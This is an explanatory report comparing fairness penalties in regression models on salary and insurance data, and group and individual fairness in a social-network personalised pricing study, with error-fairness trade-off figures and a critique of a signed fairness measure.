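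At λ = 1, the neighbourhood penalty reduced the average gap by 24% and increased the error by 6%, or 13% if measured as mean squared error. The normalised pairwise penalty at λ = 0.1 had almost the same error but reduced the gap by only 5%, so this comparison favours the neighbourhood penalty.

The ordinary pairwise penalty is harder to judge. It reduced the average gap by 60% but doubled the error. Zhao and Ng didn't test any pairwise weights between 0 and 0.1, and the two penalties have different scales, so a weaker pairwise penalty might have matched the neighbourhood penalty. The results for insurance charges don't establish which penalty offers the better trade-off either. The pairwise penalty made the model fairer, with an average local-consistency score of 0.07 against 0.29 for the neighbourhood penalty, but its error was larger, at 11,978 against 8,468.

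With the neighbourhood penalty, all 13 weights tested on the insurance data were Pareto-efficient, so every reduction in the average gap came with a larger error. At the largest weight, 500, the average gap fell by 98%, from 0.80 to 0.02. This means that the predicted charges for two similar people typically differed by about 2%, whereas without the penalty one person's were more than twice the other's.

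Zhao and Ng also tested penalties that give more weight to the people with the worst scores. On the salary data, a penalty on the average score left 7.6% of people with a score above 0.05, and the average absolute error was 8,237. Raising the scores to the fourth power reduced the share to 2.2% but increased the error to 9,319. A penalty that approximates the worst score reduced the share to 1.3%, with an error of 10,945. Reducing the share from 2.2% to 1.3% therefore added more error than reducing it from 7.6% to 2.2%.

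The definition of a neighbour also affected the error. On the salary data, the error was 5,371 when the closest 5% of pairs counted as neighbours and 6,674 when the closest 25% did. The main experiments used a slightly wider threshold, so more than a quarter of all pairs counted as neighbours. A narrower definition would probably make fairness seem to add less error, but it would also protect fewer pairs.

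The reported errors may not show the full loss of accuracy. Before training any model, Zhao and Ng removed the patterns in the features that distinguish the sensitive groups' averages, and the error of 5,252 already includes any accuracy lost in this step. They don't report how the penalties affected differences between groups in these regression tests.

The datasets may also not represent real decisions well. The salary data come from Kaggle, a website where users share datasets, and the models explained about 98% of the variance in salaries. Real salaries are rarely this predictable, so the data may be artificial. The insurance data come from university course materials.

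### Prices that pursue both kinds of fairness

Methods that train for both kinds of fairness have been tested mostly on yes/no decisions. Benítez-Peña and colleagues reviewed papers that formally combine the two, leaving out the many that mention them only as background. They define fairness for yes/no outcomes and two groups, and note that most definitions extend to regression. Some of the methods don't extend easily, such as those that choose a separate cutoff for each group or change decisions only near the cutoff.

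*Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains models to set a price for each customer of a single seller. It uses two samples of about 67,000 users each from Pokec, a Slovak social network. The users and friendships are real, but the researchers calculated each customer's willingness to pay from gender and ten randomly chosen profile features, using formulas they made up.

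The paper measures group fairness as the gap between the average prices for men and women, which may be at most 0.5. It measures individual fairness by subtracting the average price that a customer's friends pay from the customer's own price. Customers are less likely to buy if they pay more than that average, while paying less makes them more likely to buy and can almost double expected demand.

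The models maximise profit, with two additions for group fairness. One is a penalty on the gap in average prices. The other is a second model that predicts each customer's gender from the information used to set prices, while the pricing model is trained to make this prediction less accurate. The table shows results for one of the networks, under the simpler of two assumptions about demand.

| Pricing policy | Average profit | Gender gap in prices | Average difference from friends |
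|---|---|---|---|
| Same price for everyone | 5.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Personalised, ignoring friendships | 10.21 | 0.27 | +9.06 |
| Personalised, using friendships | 10.85 | 0.16 | −45.64 |
| Using friendships, no group fairness terms | 11.08 | 5.80 | −50.27 |

On the first network, group fairness reduced the gender gap in prices from 5.80 to 0.16 and lowered profit by only about 2%. On the other network, the gap fell from 1.65 to 0.14 and profit fell by about 1%. The penalty on average prices produced most of the reduction. On the first network, the gap was 3.41 without the penalty and 0.34 without the second model. The original gaps were already small relative to the seller's cost of 80 per sale, and the pricing model was not given anyone's gender.

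The results for individual fairness are much less convincing, because low prices for some people can offset high prices for others in the measure. Chen and colleagues found that the models charged more to customers with more friends. Suppose one person has three friends who know nobody else. If that person pays 130 and the friends pay 100 each, the differences between what each person pays and what their friends pay are +30, −30, −30 and −30. The average is −15, which counts as better than the 0 that results from charging everyone the same.

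Zhao and Ng's local-consistency score would give the opposite result, because it ignores the direction of each difference. With friends as the neighbours, a uniform price would have a perfect average score of 0. The policy that uses friendships would score at least 45.64, because the average absolute difference can't be smaller than the absolute value of the average difference.
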